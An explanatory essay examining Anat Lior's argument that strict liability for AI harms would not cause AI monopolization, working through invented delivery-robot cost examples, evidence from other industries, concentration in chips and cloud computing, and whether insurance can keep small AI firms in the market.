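# Anat Lior on strict liability for AI and the fear of AI monopolies

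## The objection and Lior's answer

Strict liability for artificial intelligence is a proposed legal rule under which the people who make or run an AI system pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Supporters want the rule because AI systems can injure people in ways that nobody can trace to a careless act. Some critics raise the monopoly objection, which is that only the richest companies could afford this liability, so small firms would disappear and leave the market to a few very large ones.

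Anat Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, sets out the objection and rejects it in *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization* (2021), arguing that legislators should adopt strict liability. The article, dated 22 March 2021, appeared in volume 22 of the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, on pages 90 to 126.

Legislators can still choose whether to adopt strict liability for AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) calls for strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophes. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a growing group of scholars who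 want strict liability for all AI harms, and argues against them.

### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a courier company buys a pavement robot from a small manufacturer. The robot knocks over a pedestrian, who loses $40,000 in medical bills and wages.

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. The pedestrian would have to prove, say, that the courier company skipped a brake check or sent the robot out with software it knew was faulty. If the company did everything a careful operator would do, the pedestrian bears the $40,000 cost.

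Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm of a given kind pays for it, however careful they were. If the pedestrian proves that the robot caused the injury, the courier company pays. A legislature could instead make the manufacturer liable, or both companies. US law already applies strict liability to people who keep wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products, so here the pedestrian would claim against the manufacturer. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, describes the three kinds of defect that US law recognises. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, for instance if a sensor came loose at the factory, and the manufacturer is then liable even if it took all possible care. A robot has a design defect if a reasonable alternative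 design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. Product liability for design defects is only loosely strict, although people often describe product liability as strict in general. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that the American Law Institute has, since 1998, advised judges to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

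Lior doubts that victims of AI could often prove any of the three kinds of product defect. A robot that ran exactly as its makers coded it has no manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, a victim must show that a safer design was available, which is hard when nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. And a maker can meet its duty to warn just by attaching a long list of warnings. Lior would still let a victim who can prove a defect sue over it alongside a strict liability claim.

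Liability insurance pays the damages its holder owes to others, but it does not change who is liable. If the courier company is insured, the insurer pays the pedestrian, except for any share the policy leaves to the company, and the company pays a regular premium instead of a sudden bill. A careful company benefits more from insurance under strict liability than under negligence, because care alone no longer protects it from liability.

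### The monopoly objection

Lior's abstract presents the objection as a chain of steps:

1. Strict liability raises the damages that an AI company must expect to pay.
2. Small companies lack the money to pay them.
3. Small companies therefore stay out of the market or leave it. The rule has become a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or obstacle that new firms face and established firms do not, or feel less.
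4. A few rich companies remain, with something close to a monopoly.
5. Strict liability therefore stifles innovation, and legislators should not apply it to AI.

Each step of the objection up to and including the near-monopoly is a factual claim that evidence could support or refute, and so is the claim about innovation. The advice to legislators also depends on a value judgement that losing competition and innovation would harm society more than the rule's compensation and safety would benefit it.

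The rise in expected damages is the easiest step to grant. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 delivery robots that injures 20 people a year, at $40,000 each, and suppose that five of the victims can prove carelessness. The operator pays $200,000 a year under negligence and $800,000 under strict liability, unless the new rule leads it to prevent some of the accidents. (The other $600,000 was there all along. The victims were paying it.)

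It is less obvious that small companies could not pay. A start-up with 50 such robots would injure one person a year on average and owe $40,000, so its burden per robot is the same as the large operator's. But the start-up is less able to survive bad luck. Three accidents in one year, or a single accident that left a pedestrian paralysed and owed several million dollars, could put the start-up out of business but would barely affect a giant's finances. The objection is therefore weak when it concerns average costs, and strongest when it concerns rare, large losses at companies with small reserves.

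Lior's abstract attributes the objection only to "some", but Yavar Bathaee had made it three years earlier in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), which is about AI systems whose decisions neither their makers nor their users can explain or foresee. Bathaee thinks strict liability makes sense when a designer knows how often and how badly a product injures people, because the designer can then change the product or buy adequate insurance. The maker of a black-box system may know neither. Companies with large balance sheets might accept the risk of "potentially ruinous liability" anyway, while new entrants might not. Bathaee also cites a 1991 comment by Michael Stovsky that made the same argument about biotechnology.

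This version is harder to answer than the one in Lior's abstract, because Bathaee traces the problem to unpredictability, and an insurer who cannot predict losses will struggle to price a policy. But Bathaee opposes only a blanket rule. Bathaee accepts what amounts to strict liability for AI that works autonomously in critical settings, such as a medical procedure, or that is likely to impose losses on other people. For less dangerous uses, Bathaee prefers negligence and would let a court treat the decision to deploy an opaque system as possible evidence of carelessness.

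Daniel Lyons raises a similar worry more recently in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Lyons objects to laws such as the Colorado AI Act. As Lyons describes it, the act requires organisations that use AI in "high risk" decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, to avoid algorithmic discrimination. An organisation that takes all the steps the act requires gains only a presumption that it took reasonable care, which an opponent can rebut. Lyons argues that big technology companies can absorb the testing, auditing, legal and insurance costs, that start-ups and nonprofits generally cannot, and that a few firms will end up dominating AI.

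Lyons objects to AI-specific duties like Colorado's, not to strict liability itself, and the two burden small firms differently. A firm has to pay for an audit before anyone has been harmed, and the audit may cost a firm with a hundred customers nearly as much as one with a million. Under strict liability, a firm pays damages only after an injury, and the total grows with the use of its product. Proof that compliance duties burden start-ups would therefore be weak evidence that strict liability does. Lyons would probably still dislike a strict liability statute for AI alone, since Lyons wants the law to treat a biased algorithm and a biased supervisor alike.

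### Lior's two replies

Lior answers that strict liability has no substantial connection with the monopolization of AI, which is already under way. Lior adds that insurance could soften whatever effect strict liability has on small companies' ability to enter the market and compete. Lior concludes that monopolization should not by itself make legislators give up on strict liability.

Lior's point about monopolization responds to the claim that strict liability would produce a market of a few giants. If the market is heading there without a strict liability rule, other forces must be driving it. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the rule for existing concentration, but a weaker one to Bathaee, who observed that a few large firms already held much of the AI talent and feared that strict liability would add to their lead. Even if other forces are already concentrating the market, strict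 liability could speed up the process.

By arguing that insurance would soften the effect of strict liability, Lior implicitly concedes that strict liability does small firms some harm. Insurance would help the start-up with 50 robots by turning a rare, ruinous loss into a steady cost, but only if an insurer will sell it a policy at a price it can pay. Lior has since made the wider case for insurance in two long articles. *Insuring AI* treats it as a regulatory tool, and *Innovating Liability* (2023) treats it as a support for new technology.

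### Why Lior wants strict liability

Even if both replies succeed, they only remove a reason against the rule. Lior's reasons in its favour are in other articles.

One of them is about fairness. In *The AI Accident Network*, Lior (2021) revives a 1972 idea from the legal theorist George Fletcher, who held that people who live together are entitled to roughly the same security from one another. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither has a special complaint about the risk. Fletcher called a risk nonreciprocal when one side imposes a much greater risk on the other than it receives, and he held that the victim then has a right to compensation. The courier company's risk to the pedestrian fits this description well, since the pedestrian poses almost no danger to the company.

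Fletcher's critics answered that nobody can measure such risks objectively, and Guido Calabresi's rival approach, which places liability on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, became the prominent one. Lior thinks network theory, the study of how separate items connect, can now supply the measure. Lior (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory*, an extended abstract of the argument, treats people and AI systems as points in a network. The AI systems act faster than people, repeatedly, and on many platforms at once, so they can create excessive risk even when their operators take proper care. Lior's examples are bots that spread fake news, high-frequency trading algorithms, and attacks in which many bots flood a target with traffic. The last is an odd choice, because such attacks are deliberate and can be condemned without strict liability.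 A larger problem is that counting connections shows only how many people a system can reach. Somebody still has to decide how much extra risk is too much, which was the critics' original complaint.

Lior's argument from activity levels, which draws on the economist Steven Shavell, is stronger. In a negligence case, the court considers how carefully the injurer acted but largely ignores how often. Suppose one more delivery would earn the courier company 5 cents but cause 10 cents of expected injury to passers-by, even if the robot takes all reasonable care. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for those injuries, so it makes the delivery. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for them and lose 5 cents overall, so it doesn't make the delivery.

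Strict liability is therefore meant to cause some of what the objectors fear, such as the closure of a company whose robots do more harm than they are worth. The monopoly objection has force when a company's product is worth more than the harm it does but the company has too little capital to survive a bad year.

Lior's other main argument is an analogy with employment. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer can better afford the damages or insure against them, and has a reason to choose, train and supervise staff with care. An AI system owns nothing, so Lior calls it a "judgment-proof" agent, one with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Lior therefore argues that the people who control the system should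 answer for it. The doctrine usually makes an exception for employees who go off on business of their own, but Lior thinks this can't apply to an AI system, because it has no purposes beyond its assigned tasks. Lior was still defending the analogy in August 2025, in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* about AI agents (Frazier and Lior, 2025).

The employment analogy only partly supports Lior's position. Employers normally pay only when the employee has done something wrong. In *Kerl v. Rasmussen*, a 2004 Wisconsin case that Lior quotes, the court described the doctrine as making an innocent party liable "for the tortious conduct of another". If a careful human courier collides with someone who darts out from behind a van, neither the courier nor the employer owes anything. Lior drops the requirement of wrongdoing, on the ground that an AI system cannot be liable in its own right, and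 makes the people in control directly liable. Employment law is a good model for holding a company liable when its robot blunders, but for accidents in which the robot did as well as a careful courier, Lior has to rely on the arguments about nonreciprocal risk and activity levels.

Small firms' liability also depends on whom Lior would count as being in control, which could be the owner, operator, designer, trainer or programmer. In one of Lior's examples, a security robot ran over a small child at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. Lior assumes for simplicity that the mall owned the robot, operated it and chose its route, so the mall would be liable. The designer or programmer would share the liability if they already knew of the malfunction and had failed to update the software, a condition that seems close to negligence. In another example, a technology company adopts the results of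 a hiring algorithm that favours one segment of the population. The company alone is liable if it chose the metrics, but the case for sharing liability is stronger if the designer built them in.

Where several parties are in control, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. If the operator went bankrupt, a small robot maker could have to pay the entire award. Lior also advises against a statute that names the liable party in advance, and would have that party identified case by case. That may be fairer to the parties, but it leaves a small firm and any insurer it approaches unsure how much of the risk the firm is carrying.

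Lior had already objected in 2020 to Bathaee's proposal to reserve strict liability for the most dangerous uses of AI. Lior accepts that liability might discourage innovation and calls this a major concern, but argues that a lighter rule would let the industry avoid paying for the damage it does and so weaken its incentive to improve. Lior also finds Bathaee's line between dangerous and less dangerous uses unclear, because black-box systems can impose the consequences of their failures on other people in either setting. This last argument confuses how predictable an error is with how much harm it does. A program that recommends songs may be just as opaque as one that guides a surgical instrument, but its mistakes do much less harm.

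## Judging whether strict liability would concentrate the AI market

Lior says that the AI market is already becoming monopolized and that strict liability has "no substantial connection" with this. The first claim is well supported for the chips and data centres that AI runs on, but less so for AI models. The second needs separate evidence, because a market can concentrate for several reasons at once.

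### What is concentrating AI now

An AI product depends on several markets. The small manufacturer's delivery robot might use a model that another company trained, in a data centre that a third company owns, on chips from a fourth. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found severe concentration in chips. By estimates from 2023, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the main type of AI chip. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, made the machines that print the smallest chips, and it charged up to $200 million for each.

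The research group Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few other companies could afford to keep up. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

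A company that can't buy enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, puts Amazon at 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. Their combined share was 61%, compared with 63% a year earlier and 61% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The cloud market is concentrated, but no more so than in 2023. Anthropic and SpaceX have just entered the top ten.

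Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider, which helps the leading providers stay ahead. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that a customer that switches may have to change how its business runs and hire developers who know the new system, and that some providers charge a fee for taking data out. Some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not make them switch.

Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. One of Anthropic's main suppliers is Google, which sells competing models. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson warns that dominant companies in chips, cloud computing and operating systems could use their position to take over AI services, for instance by denying rivals something they need.

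Rich companies can also buy data or buy each other. Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, partly to collect health data. In 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, one of the five AI developers with the most computing power.

Scholars disagree about whether the market for models is heading the same way. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that only a few companies can afford to train a model, and that a popular product may gather data from its users that makes it better and so more popular still. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that only the best model is expensive, and that a rival can match it cheaply six months later. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training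 costs halve every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years. They also say companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on hard problems with checkable answers, which takes good engineers but hardly any user data.

Goldstein and Salib disagree with Narechania and Sitaraman less than their articles' titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib leave out chips and cloud computing, markets they accept look substantially more concentrated than the one for models. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that freely available models can break up an oligopoly in chips or cloud computing, since those models need both. Goldstein and Salib seem right that near-copies of leading models are cheap, but the leading developers may still widen their lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing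 power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years, although Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration.

Strict liability doesn't explain Nvidia's share of the chip market, but most small AI firms make applications, a market that Narechania and Sitaraman themselves describe as booming, or models that trail the leaders by a few months. If those markets are still competitive, a badly designed liability rule could harm competition there more than it could in chips. Free models look especially exposed because their developers can't raise a price to cover the damages they expect to pay, as companies that sell models can.

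Strict liability could further concentrate a market that other causes are already concentrating, just as a rent increase can close a shop that is already losing customers to a supermarket. The direct test would be to count how many small AI firms open and close before and after a legislature adopts the rule. Without that test, a legislator has to work out who would bear the costs and look at how liability has affected other industries.

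### Fixed costs and costs that grow with sales

Suppose a large firm sells 1,000,000 licences a year for an AI product and a small firm sells 10,000 for a similar one. Each licence causes an average of $2 of harm a year, through many minor accidents. Under strict liability, the large firm pays $2 million a year in damages and the small firm pays $20,000, which is $2 a licence for each. If both raise their prices by $2, neither gains an advantage over the other.

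Now suppose that each firm must also spend $100,000 a year on lawyers and record-keeping. This adds 10 cents to the cost of each licence for the large firm and $10 for the small one. If licences sell for $50, the expense takes 0.2% of the large firm's revenue and 20% of the small firm's. The monopoly objection therefore holds for fixed costs, but not for costs that grow in proportion to sales.

Damages mostly grow with sales. Legal costs grow only partly with sales. A firm with more accidents has more claims to handle, but even a firm facing its first claim needs a lawyer who understands the technology.

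A legislator should count only the costs that strict liability would add to those of the existing rule, usually negligence. Negligence also has fixed costs, because a firm that wants to prove it took reasonable care has to document its testing and pay expert witnesses if it is sued. Under strict liability, the two sides can still argue about whether the product caused the injury and how much the firm should pay in damages, but they don't need to argue about whether the firm took reasonable care.

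This could even make strict liability the better rule for the small firm. Suppose only a quarter of the harm leads to a successful claim under negligence, so each firm pays 50 cents a licence. Strict liability then adds $1.50 a licence, or $15,000 a year for the small firm and $1.5 million for the large one. If each firm saved $15,000 a year by not having to prove it had taken care, the small firm would break even and the large firm would be $1,485,000 worse off.

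Savings on that scale may not appear, though. Claims that are easier to win will attract more claimants, and handling the extra claims costs money. Firms also have little to save if victims rarely sue under the existing rule. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars share Lior's doubt that victims of AI could usually prove a product defect, and also doubt that they could usually prove negligence. If these scholars are right, AI firms now pay for very little of the harm they do, and strict liability would add nearly the full $2 a licence.

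### Firms too poor to pay

The calculation changes if the harm comes in rare disasters. If every accident costs $20 million and the average cost stays at $2 a licence, then on average the large firm, which can afford to pay, has one accident every ten years and the small firm has one every thousand years.

The small firm has only $1 million in assets, so it can't lose more than that, however bad the accident. It expects to pay $1,000 a year, or 10 cents a licence, and its victims bear the other $1.90. Being judgment-proof gives the small firm a cost advantage over a rival that would pay its victims in full, even though the rival's product is no more dangerous.

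| Yearly cost per licence | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for many minor accidents | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Fixed legal cost of $100,000 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Damages for rare $20 million accidents | $2.00 | $0.10 |

The advantage would outweigh a fixed cost of up to about $19,000, but not one of $100,000.

A firm is worse off if it has just enough money to pay for an accident. If each accident cost $1 million, the small firm would have one every 50 years on average. It would pay in full, which would bring its expected cost back to $2 a licence but leave it with nothing after an accident. The chance of this happening within ten years would be nearly one in five. The monopoly objection is therefore more convincing for losses that a small firm could barely pay than for catastrophes far beyond its means.

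Being judgment-proof can also put customers off. Under the joint and several liability that Lior favours, a courier company might have to pay the whole award if its robot maker went bankrupt, so it would have a good reason to buy from a richer manufacturer, even at a higher price. Joint liability protects victims, but it could push business towards large firms, an effect that can't be seen from a single firm's figures.

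### Evidence from other industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to make people ill, such as some workplace hazards. By the time the victims sue, a small firm may have closed or have little money left. A large company therefore has a reason to pass its most dangerous work to small, separate firms. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They found that more small corporations entered the risky sectors after liability rules changed in the early 1970s, whereas the monopoly objection implies that fewer would.

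This is good evidence that liability doesn't always drive small firms out, but it doesn't show that competition increased. When a chemical company moves a dangerous process into a separate firm, there is one more firm, but customers have no more choice than before.

Not every study has found the same growth in the number of small firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across US states and over time, using differences in the states' hazardous waste laws. It finds that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that pollution also influenced which states adopted it. Small firms, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

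An AI company could copy the chemical company by licensing a risky system to an operator with few assets. This tactic works best when the harm takes years to appear, so it would help the maker of a delivery robot less, because the robot's victims know immediately that they are hurt. Joint liability would also make the tactic harder to use if courts treated the company that designed the system as one of the parties in control.

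An article published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, used figures from the 1970s to show that environmental regulation reduced the number of factories and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. Unlike strict liability, this regulation made factories spend money on pollution controls whether or not they had injured anyone. The result therefore supports Lyons's worry about compulsory audits and tests more than it supports the objection to strict liability.

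The evidence is mixed on the objectors' further claim that strict liability stifles innovation. In a 1993 study of US manufacturing firms, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher expected product liability costs led to more product innovation when those costs were low to moderate, and to less when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, which makes sense if firms were redesigning their products to avoid being sued.

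A doctoral dissertation, *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction*, points to the opposite conclusion. It finds that research spending and new products both fell after *Henningsen* and *Greenman*, two court decisions that shifted liability from consumers to producers. Because these decisions changed the rule itself, they are closer to what Lior proposes than a gradual rise in costs would be. But the dissertation uses industry-wide totals, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the two rulings from other changes in those industries.

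According to the Cato Institute brief *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, lawsuits over medical devices substantially slowed the introduction of new ones, but the devices that came out after a lawsuit had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) provided a natural test by shielding devices that had passed the strictest federal review from product liability suits under state law. The brief reports that litigation over those devices then declined, as did the associated loss of new products. A drop in new products is therefore not always bad, since some of the missing ones might have hurt people.

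Liability can also make companies abandon products that are worth having. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, drew on interviews at three major drug companies, simulations and other data. Garber found that liability encouraged safer designs for medical devices, but also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally thought were beneficial. A large AI company could likewise drop a risky product and rely on its others, while a start-up with one product would have to close. But a large company's withdrawal can also leave an opening for a small one, particularly one with too few assets to fear a lawsuit.

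None of the innovation findings directly compares large firms with small ones, so they are weak evidence about monopoly. They suggest that the size of the liability matters more than whether it exists. Lior's rule would probably cost AI makers more than product liability costs other manufacturers, because victims would not have to prove a defect. Whether that would take AI firms past the point at which Viscusi and Moore saw innovation fall depends on how often their systems injure people and how badly. Bathaee thinks the makers of black-box systems may not know this.

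## Judging whether insurance can keep small firms in the market

An insurer asked to cover a small AI firm has to estimate how much harm the firm's product will do, even if the firm doesn't know. Lior's second reply to the monopoly objection depends on whether insurers can make that estimate and whether small firms can afford the resulting premium.

### How a premium replaces a ruinous loss

If the small firm, with its 10,000 licences and $1 million in assets, has a $1 million accident every 50 years on average, its expected loss is $20,000 a year. But it pays nothing in nearly every year and loses all its assets in the year of an accident.

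An insurer that covers 1,000 such firms should expect 20 accidents a year, costing $20 million. In about 19 years out of 20, the number will fall between 12 and 28. If each firm pays a predictable premium of $40,000 to avoid a small chance of ruin, the insurer collects $40 million, enough to pay for 28 accidents and leave $12 million for its staff, lawyers and shareholders.

The insurer needs data on past losses to set that premium. Without that data, it can't tell a firm that will have an accident every 50 years from one that will have an accident every 10, so it will either refuse to sell a policy or charge extra for the uncertainty.

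The accidents also have to be largely independent. Suppose all 1,000 firms build on the same AI model, and once in 50 years a fault in the model causes an accident at every firm. Each firm's average loss is the same as before, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a single year after collecting $40 million.

Insurance can make firms careless because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the firm pay the first part of each claim, capping the total payout, inspecting the product, and raising the premium after an accident. These measures preserve some of the safety incentive that Lior wants from strict liability, but the first two also leave the small firm with part of the risk.

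A further danger is adverse selection, in which a pool attracts mainly high-risk firms. Suppose half the firms have expected losses of $10,000 a year and the other half $30,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $40,000, so the safer firms pay four times their expected losses. If they drop out, the average expected loss among the remaining firms is $30,000 and the premium must rise to $60,000. The insurer can prevent this by examining each firm before quoting a price, but an examination costs money even when the firm is small.

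### What the small firm would pay

Half of the small firm's $40,000 premium covers expected losses. The other half is the loading, which covers the insurer's costs, uncertainty and profit. The firm pays $4 per licence to insure against losses that average $2 per licence.

The large firm, with a million licences, expects two of these accidents a year. It can self-insure, paying losses out of its own funds instead of buying cover, so its cost stays at $2 a licence. It would have six or more in a year only about once every 60 years, and six would cost it 12% of its $50 million revenue.

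Insurance therefore saves the small firm from ruin but leaves it $2 a licence behind its rival. A better product could make up that difference on a $50 licence. The small firm would find it much harder to compete if the insurer charged at least $100,000 for any policy. The firm would then pay $10 a licence, a fifth of its revenue.

The figures are invented, but examining AI products does cost money. Lior's *E/Insuring the AI Age*, an interview study in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal (2025), describes how Armilla AI, a Toronto start-up, decides whether to cover a product. Armilla assesses 10 to 12 aspects of the product and runs 10 to 15 tests on each, at least 100 in total.

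Strict liability may account for only part of the premium, because a firm might also buy insurance under negligence. If only a quarter of the harm led to successful claims under negligence, the small firm's expected losses would be $5,000 and its premium, with the same proportion of loading, would be $10,000. Strict liability would then add $30,000, or $3 a licence. If the insurer charged a minimum of $100,000, the premium would be the same under either rule, so strict liability would add nothing. But a careful firm may go without insurance under negligence, and for that firm the full $100,000 would be a new cost.

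Some firms are too poor to want insurance. In the case of the $20 million accidents, the small firm expected to pay only 10 cents a licence, while full cover would cost it at least $4. A legislature could make the firm buy that cover, and its victims could then collect everything they were owed. But the firm would lose the cost advantage it had from being judgment-proof, so compulsory insurance would strengthen the monopoly objection.

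### Whether insurers will cover a new technology

In *Innovating Liability*, Lior disputes the idea that a technology can be too new to insure. Lior's best historical case is the steam boiler. Insurers estimated that boiler explosions killed more than 7,000 people in the United States between 1833 and 1907. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, and boiler insurers like it sent engineers to inspect their customers' equipment. They also compiled the first comprehensive accident statistics, which let engineers compare boiler designs scientifically. Explosions became much rarer.

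Fire insurers had a harder time insuring the factories of the late eighteenth century. Their experience was with domestic workshops, and from the 1790s their premiums for textile mills often failed to cover the losses. They kept selling policies, adjusted their prices as they learned, and pushed mill owners towards safer materials and designs. Satellite insurers began with simple cover for launches and later added cover for satellites in orbit and for harm to other people.

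Car insurance depended more on state intervention. When Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, insurers objected that they would have to cover everyone at premiums that were too low. Today 49 states require drivers to carry it.

These cases are good evidence that insurers can learn to price a dangerous machine. They are weaker evidence about small firms, since insurers could cover most of the country's boilers while the smallest workshops went without. Insurers may also find AI harder to learn from than boilers. About 1,000 boilers exploded in the United States between 1880 and 1886, which gave insurers plenty of data. An explosion in one town also didn't make boilers elsewhere more likely to explode, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could affect thousands of firms at once.

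Lior accepts that insurers will sometimes refuse cover, and gives three predictors of refusal: whether insurers can make a profit, what regulation exists or is coming, and whether one event could trigger many policies at once. A small maker of delivery robots looks fairly insurable by these criteria, because its robots mostly hurt people one at a time and insurers already know what a broken leg costs. A start-up that resells a large developer's model looks less insurable, because all the developer's other customers are exposed to the same faults in the model.

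If insurers prefer not to cover new technology, Lior wants regulators to ensure that its makers and users can still get insurance. That weakens the reply to the monopoly objection, because a legislator then can't rely on the market alone to protect small firms.

### What the industry told Lior

Lior's study in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal cites about 20 interviews held between June 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included brokers, companies that make or use AI, and underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. The insurance broker WTW supported the research, and Lior is a consultant to Testudo, one of the AI insurance start-ups in the study. These ties are a reason for some caution about Lior's optimism about the market, although many of the interviewees were less optimistic.

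The underwriters had very little loss data. Those at big cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data leaks, said they had seen too few AI claims to make decisions about the market. Most of the brokers, traditional insurers and customers wanted to wait and see. Claire Davey of Relm Insurance, which had just launched three AI policies, thought insurers could work from similar risks instead of waiting for a history of AI losses.

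Poor data can lead insurers to charge too little or too much. Josh Fourie, a co-founder of the AI insurer CoverYourAI, told Lior that early cyber insurers badly underestimated the risk from attacks such as ransomware, but that insurers now overestimate the risk from AI. If Fourie is right, small firms face a higher loading than the risk of their products justifies, and it should fall as insurers gather claims data.

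Lior also found a weakness in the safeguards against carelessness and bad risks. When insurers compete hard, a firm that dislikes one insurer's questions about safety can go to another that asks fewer. This makes it easier for a small firm to get cover, but the insurer knows less about what it is covering.

The largest companies have other ways to pay. Matt Gaschel, who manages corporate risk and insurance at Amazon, told Lior that Amazon can use the bond markets or its captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Amazon still buys cyber insurance from outside insurers, but Gaschel expects it eventually to buy only the minimum its contracts require. He put the usual minimum for cyber cover at $10 million to $25 million. A small supplier with the same contract requirement would have to buy the cover at whatever price an insurer charged.

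Insurers are wary of companies like Amazon because a single failure could harm so many customers. Gaschel predicted that a cloud outage of 24 to 48 hours would drive insurers out of the market. The specialist AI insurers told Lior they were aiming at small and medium-sized firms instead. So the emerging insurance market suits the firms Lior wants to protect, although a very large company that can do without insurance also avoids paying the loading.

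Lior concludes that the law has to change first, because insurers see no need for new policies until new liabilities appear. Mark Titmarsh, a co-founder of Testudo, gave the example of laws that made companies report data breaches, which exposed them to fines and lawsuits and so helped create the cyber insurance market. A legislator who waits for a mature AI insurance market before adopting strict liability might therefore wait a long time. But if strict liability comes first, small firms would have to survive until the new policies are available. An underwriting manager at a large cyber insurer said that insurers look closely at whether a law lets private citizens sue and whether it fixes the damages in advance. Laws that do both can lead insurers to restrict cover or raise premiums.

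### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that many firms already have silent AI cover, which means their ordinary policies cover AI harms without mentioning or excluding AI. They expect policies written specifically for AI to grow from today's "tiny bits" into a large market, as cyber insurance did. They also want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, so that doubts about insuring one kind don't affect the others. This would help the maker of a delivery robot, whose insurer can price a collision with a pedestrian without knowing what a chatbot's copyright infringements might cost.

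Their forecast agrees with Lior's history, but it isn't fully independent support, because Lior relies heavily on Abraham's earlier book about liability and insurance. It also concerns the long run. Cyber insurers were still working out how to set prices in the late 1990s, and a start-up that needs a policy this year can't wait decades for one.

Silent cover was common when Lior did the interviews. The software company UiPath saw no reason to buy a separate AI policy, because its existing policies didn't exclude AI. But an executive at WTW predicted that insurers would rewrite their policies, since unclear wording tends to favour the customer. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries and found widespread use of generative AI. An insurer whose policies don't mention AI may therefore be covering AI risk across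 much of its business without having charged for it.

Many insurers have asked to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of these requests by April 2026, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that a lack of insurance could restrict many American businesses' use of AI almost as much as a ban. The 80% is a share of requests, not policies, so it doesn't show how many firms have lost cover. But the approvals do make silent cover a poor basis for Lior's reply. If an insurer adds an exclusion, a large company can self-insure, but a small one may have to buy a second policy or go without.

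Strict liability could open another gap in insurance coverage. Many technology firms rely on errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in their products and services. Some people in the industry told Lior that these policies pay only if the insured firm was negligent. If they are right, a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution could be strictly liable to a victim, and its policy wouldn't cover the claim.

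Several insurers sell policies written for AI, but few of those that Lior described in 2025 would clearly pay the injured pedestrian:

- Vouch, an American insurer for start-ups, said it covered more than 500 AI companies. Its policy covers lawsuits over AI errors, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property, and its price depends partly on the company's size and past claims.
- Armilla sells a warranty that refunds a customer's licence fees if an AI model fails to perform as promised. The refund can't exceed the fees the customer paid, and the premium is a percentage of them.
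- CoverYourAI pays businesses for interruptions that an AI product causes. It doesn't cover injuries, property damage or legal costs.
- Relm sells a policy for organisations whose existing liability insurance may exclude AI.

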